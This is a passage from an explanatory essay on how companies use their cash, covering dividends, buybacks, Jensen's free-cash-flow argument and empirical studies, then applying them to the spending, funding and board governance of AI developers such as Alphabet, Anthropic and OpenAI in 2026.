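If the company needs the $1,000 for a project that will be worth exactly what it costs, it can still pay the dividend and raise the money again by selling about 11.1 new shares at $90 each. The company is then worth $10,000 again. Its original shareholders own 90 percent of it, worth $9,000, and still have the $1,000 dividend.

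Miller and Modigliani had published a similar theorem about borrowing in 1958. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* illustrates it with a joke by the baseball player Yogi Berra, who asked for his pizza in twelve slices instead of six because he was particularly hungry.

The argument about dividends assumes that nobody pays tax, that selling shares costs nothing, that investors know as much as managers, and that managers never waste the money they keep. None of these assumptions is quite true, and each matters in a different way.

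### Taxes, fees and private information

Taxes give shareholders a reason to prefer buybacks to dividends. At a tax rate of 15 percent, someone who receives $100 in dividends pays $15. Someone who sells the company a share for $100 usually pays tax only on their profit, so if the share cost them $80, they pay $3. The United States has charged companies a 1 percent tax on buybacks since the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

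A dividend tax may not be a good reason for a company to keep its money. Say it has $100 and can earn 10 percent on it in a year. At a tax rate of 15 percent, shareholders keep $85 if the company pays the money out now. If it reinvests for a year and then pays out $110, they keep $93.50, which is 10 percent more. At a rate of 38.6 percent, they would keep $61.40 now or $67.54 in a year, again 10 percent more. The tax takes the same fraction either way, so it doesn't change which choice is better. It does affect a young company that has to sell new shares, because it lowers the return on money that investors have not yet put in.

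A company can avoid fundraising fees by keeping cash it will soon need. If raising $1,000 costs $50, a company that pays out $1,000 in May and raises it again in June has wasted $50.

Private information can do more damage. Suppose our company has paid out its $1,000 and then finds a project that costs $1,000 and will be worth $1,100. Its managers know that the existing business is worth $12,000, but investors still think it is worth $9,000 and will pay only $90 a share. To raise the money, the company must give new investors a tenth of the enlarged business. The original shareholders would then own 90 percent of a company worth $13,100, or $11,790. They have $12,000 without the project, so managers who serve them will turn it down. If the company had kept its cash, the project would have made them $100 richer. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf developed this argument in the early 1980s.

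### Jensen's case for paying out

Cash is worth less to shareholders if they expect managers to waste it. If investors think our company will spend its $1,000 on a takeover worth only $600, they will value the company at $9,600, or $96 a share. A believable promise to pay out the cash instead would raise the price to $100.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that is worth more than it costs, given the company's cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors could expect elsewhere for taking a similar risk. Jensen's argument implies that a company should reinvest only while the expected return exceeds the cost of capital, and pay out the remaining cash.

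For example, a company with $1,000 and a cost of capital of 10 percent might be considering three projects that cost $300 each and have expected returns of 18, 12 and 6 percent. It should carry out the first two and pay out the remaining $400. The third would make shareholders poorer because it returns less than the cost of capital, even though a manager could truthfully say that the three projects together earn 12 percent.

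Jensen thought managers had several reasons to break this rule. A bigger company gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies also reward middle managers with promotions, which are easier to offer when the company is growing. Finally, managers who fund projects with the company's own cash do not have to persuade outside investors that the projects are good.

Jensen doubted that dividends alone would solve the problem, because managers can promise a higher dividend and cut it later. Debt is a stronger promise because if a company borrows money to buy back shares, managers have to pay out future cash as interest, and lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if they don't. Too much debt makes bankruptcy a serious risk, so he recommended borrowing only until the extra costs match the extra benefits. He expected debt to help most at companies with plenty of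 cash and few good projects. Fast-growing companies with no free cash flow need it less, since they regularly have to ask investors for money, which lets investors judge their plans.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. People then used less oil, and the industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve. It was still very profitable, and in 1984 the ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration and development, although estimates of the value added by each dollar spent ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. When Phillips, Unocal and Arco later cut their spending and bought back between 25 and 50 percent of their shares, their shareholders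 gained 20 to 35 percent.

The oil companies show why high profits are a poor guide to how much a company should reinvest. Their existing wells were earning more even as the returns on new wells fell. Jensen admitted that some of the takeovers failed partly through bad luck, because the minerals industry collapsed soon after oil companies bought into it. He also noted that share prices generally rose when companies announced unexpected payouts. That fits his theory, but investors may also have taken a payout as a sign that managers expected good profits.

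### The case for keeping cash

A cash reserve is a form of insurance. If sales suddenly fall, a company can use it to pay wages and finish good projects without selling shares at a low price. In *Idiosyncratic Firm Risk, Cash Holdings and Lumpy Investment*, Di Nola (2018) examines whether less predictable cash flows at individual companies explain much of the long rise in corporate cash.

Cash also makes a company less dependent on lenders. If a loan falls due during a financial crisis and no bank will renew it, a company without enough cash may have to sell a good factory for half its value to repay the loan.

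The reserve may also pay for projects that outsiders undervalue, as in the example of the business that was secretly worth $12,000. This reason for holding cash is strongest for research, because a company can't easily prove that an idea is good without revealing it to competitors.

Shareholders who received a company's cash could earn little more on anything equally safe, so the low return on cash, a common objection to reserves, does not alone make them wasteful. The greater danger is that the company will eventually spend the money badly. In January 2012, Karl Smith published a mock letter from Apple to its shareholders, which Gruber (2012) quoted and ridiculed. In it, Apple said it needed its "war chest" to fight off a future competitor, and that after spending the cash it would mortgage the company and then go bankrupt, leaving shareholders with nothing. Gruber thought it absurd to treat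 Apple's bankruptcy as inevitable, but the letter illustrates a real weakness in the case for reserves. If a company spends its whole reserve postponing a decline, its shareholders would have done better to take the money at the start.

### Microsoft, Apple and Google

In July 2004, Microsoft (2004) announced a special dividend of $3 a share, about $32 billion in total, and plans to buy back up to $30 billion of its stock over four years. Together with a higher regular dividend, the plan would return as much as $75 billion to shareholders.

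Microsoft had kept the money partly as insurance against lawsuits. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Big Dividend, Buyback Announced* (2004), investors had long demanded some of it, but the company said it would wait until it had resolved most of the litigation. The lawsuits justified a reserve, but not one so large. Mail & Guardian's *Microsoft to buy back $30bn in stock* (2004) put the cash at about $56 billion and reported a European Union fine equivalent to $605 million, about 1 percent of that amount.

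Microsoft had also considered a big acquisition. Associated Press' *Microsoft will return cash to stockholders* (2004) reported that the company had recently started merger talks with the German software maker SAP but abandoned them because the deal would be too complex. The merger might have paid off, but it was the sort of purchase that worried Jensen. Bill Gates pledged his share of the special dividend, about $3 billion, to his foundation. Friedman would have approved of the company distributing the money and a shareholder choosing the cause.

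In March 2012, two months after the mock letter, Apple announced a quarterly dividend and $10 billion of buybacks. It had nearly $100 billion in cash and securities and had paid no dividend since 1995. It later increased its payouts greatly, and in 2013 it borrowed $17 billion to help fund them, largely because much of its cash was abroad and bringing it home would have incurred US tax. The loan resembled Jensen's remedy, but Apple could repay it so easily that it put little pressure on managers.

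In its 2024 financial year, Apple spent about $95 billion on buybacks, $15 billion on dividends and $31 billion on research and development, up from $3.4 billion on research and development in 2012. Apple could afford both payouts and research, so it is weak evidence about companies that have to choose between them.

In a July 2012 debate with Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, the investor Peter Thiel said Google had $30 billion to $50 billion in cash and "no idea how to invest that money in technology effectively" (Barnett, *Transcript*, Fortune, 2012). He argued that if technology were advancing quickly, a company should be able to invest all its money at a large profit, especially when interest rates were near zero. Schmidt replied that "there are limits that are not cash", such as recruiting, real estate and regulation.

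A company can have excellent ideas and still be unable to use another $10 billion. If it can hire only 1,000 good engineers this year, it will put them on its best projects, and more money will not get it more good engineers. So Thiel was too quick to conclude that Google had run out of ideas, although Marginal Revolution's *Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012) credited him with the "knockout punch".

Schmidt explained why Google did not spend the money, but not why it kept it instead of paying it out. If something other than cash was limiting Google's growth, then under Jensen's rule it should have paid the money out unless it expected the limits to ease or wanted the cash as insurance. The limits did ease, and Google's parent company now spends more than $50 billion a year, much of it on data centers for AI. But Google's profits since 2012 have been many times larger than its reserve that year, so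 it might have paid out the money and still made most of the same investments.

### What eleven companies did with a windfall

Jensen's theory is hard to test on ordinary companies, because a company that has just made a lot of money usually has good projects to spend it on too. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studies companies that received cash without getting better opportunities. It starts with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits in the 1980s and narrows the list to eleven winners. Each had received a large award for something that hardly affected its current business, such as the infringement of a patent on a product it no longer made.

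After tax and legal fees, the median award equalled 22 percent of the company's assets. Most of the companies had poor prospects. At the median company, investors valued each dollar of assets recorded in the accounts at 52 cents, which suggests that investing more in the business would have destroyed value. Managers acting for shareholders should have paid out most of the award or used it to reduce debt.

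| What happened after the award | Median, as a percentage of the award |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6 |
| Total spending on acquisitions | 101 |
| Increase in dividends | 0 |
| Increase in share buybacks | 15 |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16 |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15 |

Each row shows a separate median, so the rows do not add up to 100. The most troubled companies went into new industries. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. In most buybacks, companies bought shares from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers, rather than from shareholders in general. After three years, the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had put the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions into an account earning 10 percent.

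The three companies that left the cash alone and made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a manager who saves the money may attract a buyer who wastes it.

Jamesbury, an equipment maker, was a partial exception. When it announced the win, its market value rose by more than the award, and it built a plant for new products. Investors may have thought it had previously lacked the money for a good project, as Myers and Majluf's theory would predict. But its investments also lost money by the three-year measure.

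The results are strong evidence that these managers did not put shareholders first. But Blanchard and colleagues say their sample is too small for definitive conclusions, and a successful company may not act as struggling companies did in the 1980s.

### What a dollar of cash is worth

In a much larger study, *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) found that investors valued a dollar of cash held by a poorly governed company at 42 to 88 cents. Good governance roughly doubled this value.

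Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith explain their method in an earlier version of the paper (2005). They studied 1,958 American companies between 1990 and 2003, using two main signs of good governance: few defences against takeovers, and large institutional shareholders who could monitor managers. They compared companies in the top third on each measure with those in the bottom third, and estimated how much a company's market value rose when it added a dollar of cash, after allowing for changes in its profits, debt and other finances.

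They also tracked excess cash, meaning cash beyond what a company of that kind would normally need. Companies with many takeover defences used up more than half of it within five years, while those with few defences largely kept theirs. When poorly governed companies ran down their excess cash, their returns on assets fell. By their measure of excess cash, Microsoft had more relative to its sales than almost 95 percent of companies.

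A large cash reserve is not in itself a sign of bad management, and the worst managers may have little cash left because they have already spent it. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) describe the wider evidence on governance within individual companies as inconclusive. Some researchers have found no significant link between governance and how much cash a company holds.

Companies also choose their own takeover defences, so well-governed and poorly governed companies may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. A share price reflects only what shareholders expect to receive, so if managers spent a dollar on something worth 50 cents to shareholders and 70 cents to customers, the spending would look like waste in this study.

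### A tax cut that raised payouts but not investment

In 2003, the United States cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent. If dividends compete with investment, making them more attractive might reduce investment. Supporters of the cut expected it to increase investment, hoping that investors would provide money for new projects more cheaply.

Total business investment rose 31 percent over the next five years, but it had risen 34 percent in the five years after the recession of the early 1990s without any such tax cut. In *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, Yagan (2015) therefore compared American C-corporations, whose shareholders pay dividend tax, with a comparison group of S-corporations, whose shareholders don't. Both types operate in the same industries, and their investment had followed similar trends before 2003. Yagan used tax returns from 73,188 companies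 between 1996 and 2008.

Payouts by C-corporations immediately rose 21 percent relative to those by S-corporations, but investment and employees' pay did not change detectably. Standard economic models had predicted an increase in investment at least two and a half times the largest effect consistent with the data. The result fits the earlier example in which a dividend tax takes the same fraction whether a company pays out now or later.

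Yagan's study is only an indirect test of whether large payouts harm investment. The increase in payouts was large as a percentage but small in dollars, so it could have displaced an equally small amount of investment. Most of the companies were private, and the tax cut was due to expire, which may have weakened its effect. In the Tax Foundation article *Are Dividend Taxes Harmless?*, Entin and Schuyler object to Yagan's assumptions and procedures and reject the conclusion that lower dividend taxes would not promote growth.

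### Are buybacks starving investment?

Lazonick (2014) argues in *Profits Without Prosperity* that American companies pay out far too much of their profits. He says that large companies used to reinvest their profits, especially in their employees, who gained higher pay and more secure jobs, but that since the 1980s executives have cut jobs and given the money to shareholders. He studied 449 companies in the S&P 500 between 2003 and 2012 and found that they spent 54 percent of their profits on buybacks and 37 percent on dividends. He considers the remaining 9 percent far too little for investment or higher wages.

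Lazonick also thinks executives have a selfish reason to prefer buybacks. A large buyback can push up the share price, and in 2012 the 500 highest-paid American executives received 78 percent of their pay from stock options and stock awards. Jensen had the opposite worry, that managers would keep the money to build empires.

In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, Fried and Wang (2018) found an even higher payout for the next period they studied, but argued that this figure is misleading because companies also receive money from shareholders.

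| Researchers | Companies and years | What they counted | Percentage of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazonick | 449 in the S&P 500, 2003–2012 | Buybacks and dividends | 91 |
| Fried and Wang | S&P 500, 2007–2016 | Buybacks and dividends | 96 |
| Fried and Wang | S&P 500, 2007–2016 | Buybacks and dividends, minus new shares | 50 |
| Fried and Wang | All American public companies, 2007–2016 | Buybacks and dividends, minus new shares | 41 |

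Most of the gap comes from companies issuing new shares. Companies in the S&P 500 paid shareholders $7 trillion over the decade but issued $3.3 trillion in shares, so the net payout was $3.7 trillion. Smaller public companies took in about $400 billion more from shareholders than they paid out, which lowers the percentage further.

Fried and Wang count shares that companies give to employees as well as those they sell for cash. To see why, suppose a company pays an engineer with $100 of new shares, the engineer sells them to an investor, and the company spends $100 buying shares back. Shareholders as a group have paid $100 and received $100, and the company has in effect paid the engineer in cash. Lazonick's figure would nevertheless include the $100 as a payout to shareholders.

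Fried and Wang (2018) point out in *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?* that profit is also a poor measure of what a company can invest, because accountants have already subtracted research spending. Ignoring tax, a company that earns $100 before research costs and spends $30 on research reports a profit of $70. It can pay out 100 percent of that profit and still have invested $30.

Lazonick's percentages therefore do not show that companies lacked money to invest. Public companies' spending on research and equipment reached a record during the decade, and their cash balances grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. Fried and Wang add that shareholders can reinvest their payouts in private companies, which employ most American workers.

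Lazonick's complaint about pay is harder to dismiss, because a company can have plenty of money for research and still share too little of its success with employees. The shares that reduce the net payout include those given to the executives he criticizes. Fried and Wang accept that some companies may pay out too much under pressure from shareholders, but their totals cannot show which companies do, or how much companies would have invested if buybacks had been illegal.

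Changes in the law provide a better test. Elliot Tobin and Charles Wang studied 17 countries that legalized buybacks between 1985 and 2010. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, legalization raised public companies' investment by 8.0 to 9.8 percent. The whole increase came from companies that did not buy back shares in the first two years, which were typically younger and smaller and had less cash. Mature companies seem to have paid out money that investors then put into growing ones. Other reforms made at the same time may explain part of the increase, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that buybacks generally reduce investment across an economy.

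### What each view of purpose recommends

Suppose a company has $400 million to spare and could spend $100 million on each of four projects. The table gives the present value of what each project would bring in, before subtracting its cost.

| Project | Value to shareholders | Value to others |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient machines | $120m | $0 |
| Better customer support | $90m | $40m to customers |
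| Retraining workers whose jobs will disappear | $80m | $50m to employees |
| Buying an unrelated business | $70m | $0 |

Under shareholder primacy, the company should buy the machines and pay out $300 million. A customer-first board might also improve customer support. Shareholders would get $210 million of value for the $200 million spent, so they would probably earn the acceptable return that Martin requires. Under the stakeholder view, the board might pay for the retraining too, though it would have to decide how much of the shareholders' money a worker's gain is worth.

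Under the shareholder welfare view, the answer depends on how much shareholders care about the workers. If they took the money as a dividend, they would have to spend $50 million to give the workers $50 million. The retraining gives the workers the same benefit and costs shareholders only $20 million, so the company can help the workers more cheaply than its shareholders can. Microsoft had no such advantage over Gates's foundation, so it made sense for Microsoft to pay the dividend and leave the giving to Gates.

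Nobody should want the company to buy the unrelated business. Jensen's warning about waste is therefore useful under every view, and the evidence from the lawsuit winners does not favour shareholder primacy in particular. But a manager who wants a bigger company can more easily defend the purchase if the board also cares about jobs, by claiming that a larger group will offer employees more secure careers.

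The views also differ on how much cash to keep for a bad year. Diversified shareholders can absorb the failure of one company fairly easily, unlike an employee with specialized skills or a hospital that depends on the company's software. A board that cared about such employees and customers might keep a larger reserve than shareholders would choose.

A reserve also protects a company's purpose from its investors. Jensen wanted managers to keep returning to investors for money so that investors would judge their plans. But investors who care only about profit may refuse to fund a safety measure that protects outsiders, and a company with enough cash can pay for it anyway.

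## How AI companies and their backers use their cash

By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were spending more on data centers, chips and other equipment than their businesses brought in. Anthropic still had a large cash reserve, but it had promised to spend several times that amount on computing power.

### From idle cash to new shares

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $26.2 billion between July and September 2026 but spent more cash than it took in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a smaller shortfall at Meta. Amazon had the largest shortfall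 of the three, according to *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026).

| Company and period | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta, July–September 2026 | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn |

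A company can be very profitable while its cash runs down, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center that lasts ten years, its cash falls by $10 billion when it builds the data center, but its first-year profit falls by only about $1 billion. In one quarter, Alphabet subtracted $8.4 billion from its profit for wear on its property and equipment, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter.

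Payouts to shareholders were much larger a few years ago. In 2024, Alphabet spent about $62 billion on buybacks and $7 billion on dividends, and Meta spent about $30 billion and $5 billion. Amazon bought back no shares and paid no dividends that year. Between July and September 2026, Alphabet bought back no shares, sold $12.4 billion of new ones and borrowed $28.7 billion. But a company can sometimes invest heavily and still make payouts. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft spent about $65 billion on property and equipment and had enough cash left for $24 billion of dividends and $18 billion of buybacks.

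Google's change stands out because Peter Thiel mocked the company in 2012 for holding cash it could not invest. In June 2026, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. It has $1.08 trillion in commitments to future spending, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

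A company can report negative free cash flow and still waste money in the way Jensen warned about. Suppose a company brings in $10 billion, has good projects that cost $6 billion and spends $12 billion in total. Its accounts show free cash flow of −$2 billion. In Jensen's sense it had $4 billion of free cash flow, and it spent that money and another $2 billion on bad projects.

It is too early to tell whether the AI companies are doing this. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Amazon expects its cloud sales to grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years, so customers want the computing power. But the oil companies of the 1980s were also highly profitable while their new wells lost money. The returns on the data centers that companies are building now will depend on what customers pay several years from now.

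Investors have begun to worry. Meta's shares fell 7 percent in a day in October, although its revenue and adjusted earnings had beaten forecasts (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon's also fell 7 percent, in after-hours trading (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's fell more than 11 percent, though partly because of slow growth in its search business.

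Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but in May its managers had shown the board three scenarios suggesting it would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. From January 2027, Meta will be able to sell a new class of non-voting shares, which would raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Buyers who doubted his plans could only pay less for those shares or refuse to buy them.

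### Anthropic's reserve and its promises

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the first half of the year, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Its public and private share sales in November brought in about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Added to the $131 billion, that makes about $248 billion, ignoring anything it earned or spent in between.

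Anthropic's commitments are much larger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts them at $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Google's cloud business alone is due to receive $121.3 billion.

| Anthropic in late 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash before the November share sales | $131bn |
| Cash kept from the sales | $117bn |
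| Revenue, July–September | $17.0bn |
| Commitments due in the year after September 30 | $70.7bn |
| All commitments | $895.4bn |

The cash would cover the first year's commitments three and a half times over but only about 28 percent of the total, so Anthropic needs customers or investors to provide most of the money. Four quarters of revenue at the latest rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. But revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and the commitments look much easier to afford if that growth continues.

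Making smaller long-term commitments to buy computing power would also have cost money. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million from April to June, then a loss of $567 million from July to September. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

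Anthropic has told investors that it will not pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Jensen's case for payouts is weaker for companies like Anthropic that are growing fast and regularly ask investors for money.

OpenAI has disclosed much less. As a private company, it does not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot compare its cash with its commitments in the same way. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI had put off its own public share sale until 2027. By December, OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

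### Suppliers who lend and invest

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot draw any of this money as cash. The notes charge 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow in three years to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

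Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to certain milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a loan facility that Amazon also offers, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips.

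A supplier that invests in its own customer may judge the customer's plans less strictly than other investors do. Suppose a chipmaker and a pension fund each buy $1 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the chipmaker's money on chips that cost $400 million to make. If each stake later falls to $500 million, the pension fund has lost $500 million. The chipmaker is still $100 million ahead, because it got its $1 billion back when it sold the chips and spent only $400 million making them.

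This assumes that the chipmaker could not have sold the same chips to someone else. If other buyers were waiting, it gained nothing extra from the sale and risked as much as the pension fund did. Suppliers therefore have the strongest reason to finance a doubtful expansion when they have spare capacity.

### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google owned about 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the November sales, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Neither do the shares that the seven technology companies bought in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these shares as mainly "strategic business partners".

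Funders without votes can still influence a company that keeps needing money. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, so it will run out in five months. It wants to delay a new model for three months of safety tests. An investor considering a further $20 billion can ask it not to delay, and the board knows the company could run out of money if the investor declines to invest. If the developer had $100 billion, the board could refuse the request much more easily.

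A funder can sometimes influence managers through the conditions of its funding, without asking them for anything. If a loan depends on revenue, managers know that delaying a product could lose the company the loan as well as the sales. If an investment depends on installing chips, they have a reason to install them on schedule. Both conditions raise the financial cost of caution, although neither is about safety.

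A supplier can also threaten to withhold something that a company cannot quickly buy elsewhere. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and according to InterCapital, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic could probably afford another supplier but might not find one with enough chips.

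Zinner points out that even if suppliers have such rights, this does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers also depend on their customers. Google would lose one of its largest cloud contracts if Anthropic failed, so a threat to cut off funding might not be believable.

In November's private sale, Google paid about $10 billion for Anthropic shares, which reduced the further funding it had offered from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD paid $2.5 billion of the $5 billion it had promised. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions first. It still depends on its funders, because it will probably need more money to meet its remaining commitments.

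### Would larger payouts make AI safer?

Jensen argued for payouts as a way to limit waste, but one could extend his argument to AI safety. If developers had to return their profits to investors and ask for the money back, the investors might refuse to fund some of the race to build more powerful models.

Investors would mainly refuse projects they expected to be unprofitable. A dangerous model can be very profitable, as the solvent was for the paint factory's shareholders, and investors who care only about returns would fund it. October's falls in share prices reflected worries about returns, and Anthropic's record share sale followed a month later.

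Apple provides some evidence that a company that holds back from buying AI chips slows only itself, because its rivals use the chips instead. Apple was slow to buy the chips used to train AI models, and by the time it wanted more, Amazon, Microsoft and others had bought much of the world's supply. Stratechery's *Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity* quotes a Bloomberg report that Apple's models took longer to train as a result. Apple's payouts to shareholders did not cause the delay. Its operations brought in about $118 billion of cash in its 2024 financial year, and it paid out most of that, but it could have afforded both the chips and large payouts.

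Shareholders who receive a dividend from one AI company can use it to buy shares in a rival. Larger payouts would therefore slow the whole industry only if shareholders put much of the money into something other than AI, or if every developer faced the same limit.

The opposite argument is that reinvestment pays for safety research. When Anthropic (2026) raised money from investors in May, it said it expected the money to advance its work on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and that it also planned to expand its computing power and products. The same computers can run safety experiments, train stronger models or serve customers, so the size of the commitments is a poor guide to how much Anthropic spends on safety.

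If a developer spends a tenth of its budget on safety and that budget grows from $10 billion to $20 billion, safety research gets another $1 billion and everything else gets another $9 billion. The world is safer only if the extra research reduces risk by more than the extra spending on capabilities increases it. Anthropic's forecasts suggest that capabilities could soon advance very quickly. In November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger further safety rules.

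### Whom a cash reserve protects against

A developer with a large reserve can pay for safety measures that investors oppose, but it can also ignore investors who demand caution. If it did not need more money, shareholders who feared that a model was unsafe could not stop its release by withholding funds. This follows from Jensen's account of managers who escape outside judgment, although he did not apply it to safety. Whether a reserve makes AI safer therefore depends on whether managers or investors are more careful.

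Anthropic's reserve also gives it less freedom than its size suggests. If the company stopped selling its models for a year, it would still owe roughly $70 billion under its contracts, unless suppliers let it cancel or it found someone else to use the computers. Like the debt Jensen recommended, these contracts force the company to pay out cash, but in return it gets more computing power, which it then has to use profitably.

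Even a developer that could afford to slow down might decide not to. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would let evaluators work inside it, but would slow the development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic had $131 billion at the time, so a shortage of cash did not keep it from slowing down alone.

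## How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI divide control between mission and investors

A developer with enough cash can slow down if its board wants to, so it matters who chooses the board. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with a legal commitment to benefit the public, and all needed billions of dollars from investors. A charitable foundation now appoints OpenAI's directors, while a trust and the founders share that power at Anthropic. xAI dropped its commitment after just over a year.

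### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, and OpenAI's leaders decided they would need billions for computing power. They could not sell shares in the nonprofit, because a nonprofit has no owners.

In 2019, OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The table shows how the cap would work for a $10 million investment.

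| Investor's share of the profits without a cap | What the investor gets | What the nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | $0 |
| $1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $3bn | $1bn | $2bn |

An investor who has already received $1 billion gains nothing from another $2 billion of profit, and so has no financial reason to want the company to take risks to earn it. Before reaching the cap, the investor has the same incentives as any other shareholder. An investment that grows by 50 percent a year takes more than eleven years to reach 100 times its original value, so the cap would have made little difference to the first investors for a long time.

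The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors elected none of the directors, who chose their own successors. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

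### What the nonprofit gave up

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can go to court to protect a charity's assets, were both examining the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion that October, with the nonprofit renamed the OpenAI Foundation and the business becoming OpenAI Group PBC.

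The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Investors and employees exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares. The foundation initially owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

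In return, the foundation lost its claim to all profits above the caps. OpenAI never published most of the later caps, so outsiders cannot calculate what that claim was worth. For example, if investors had put in $10 billion with an average cap of ten times their money, the first $100 billion of profit would have gone to them and any profit beyond that to the foundation.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of the shares |
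|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $0 | $13bn |
| $135bn | $35bn | $35bn |
| $1,000bn | $900bn | $260bn |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares than with profit caps if the company is moderately successful, and much worse if it becomes enormously profitable. The caps mattered most in the second case, because they would have sent most of the profits to the nonprofit. But they also made it harder to raise money. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its 2025 investment conditional on the restructuring. With less money, the company might have stayed too small to earn any profits above the caps.

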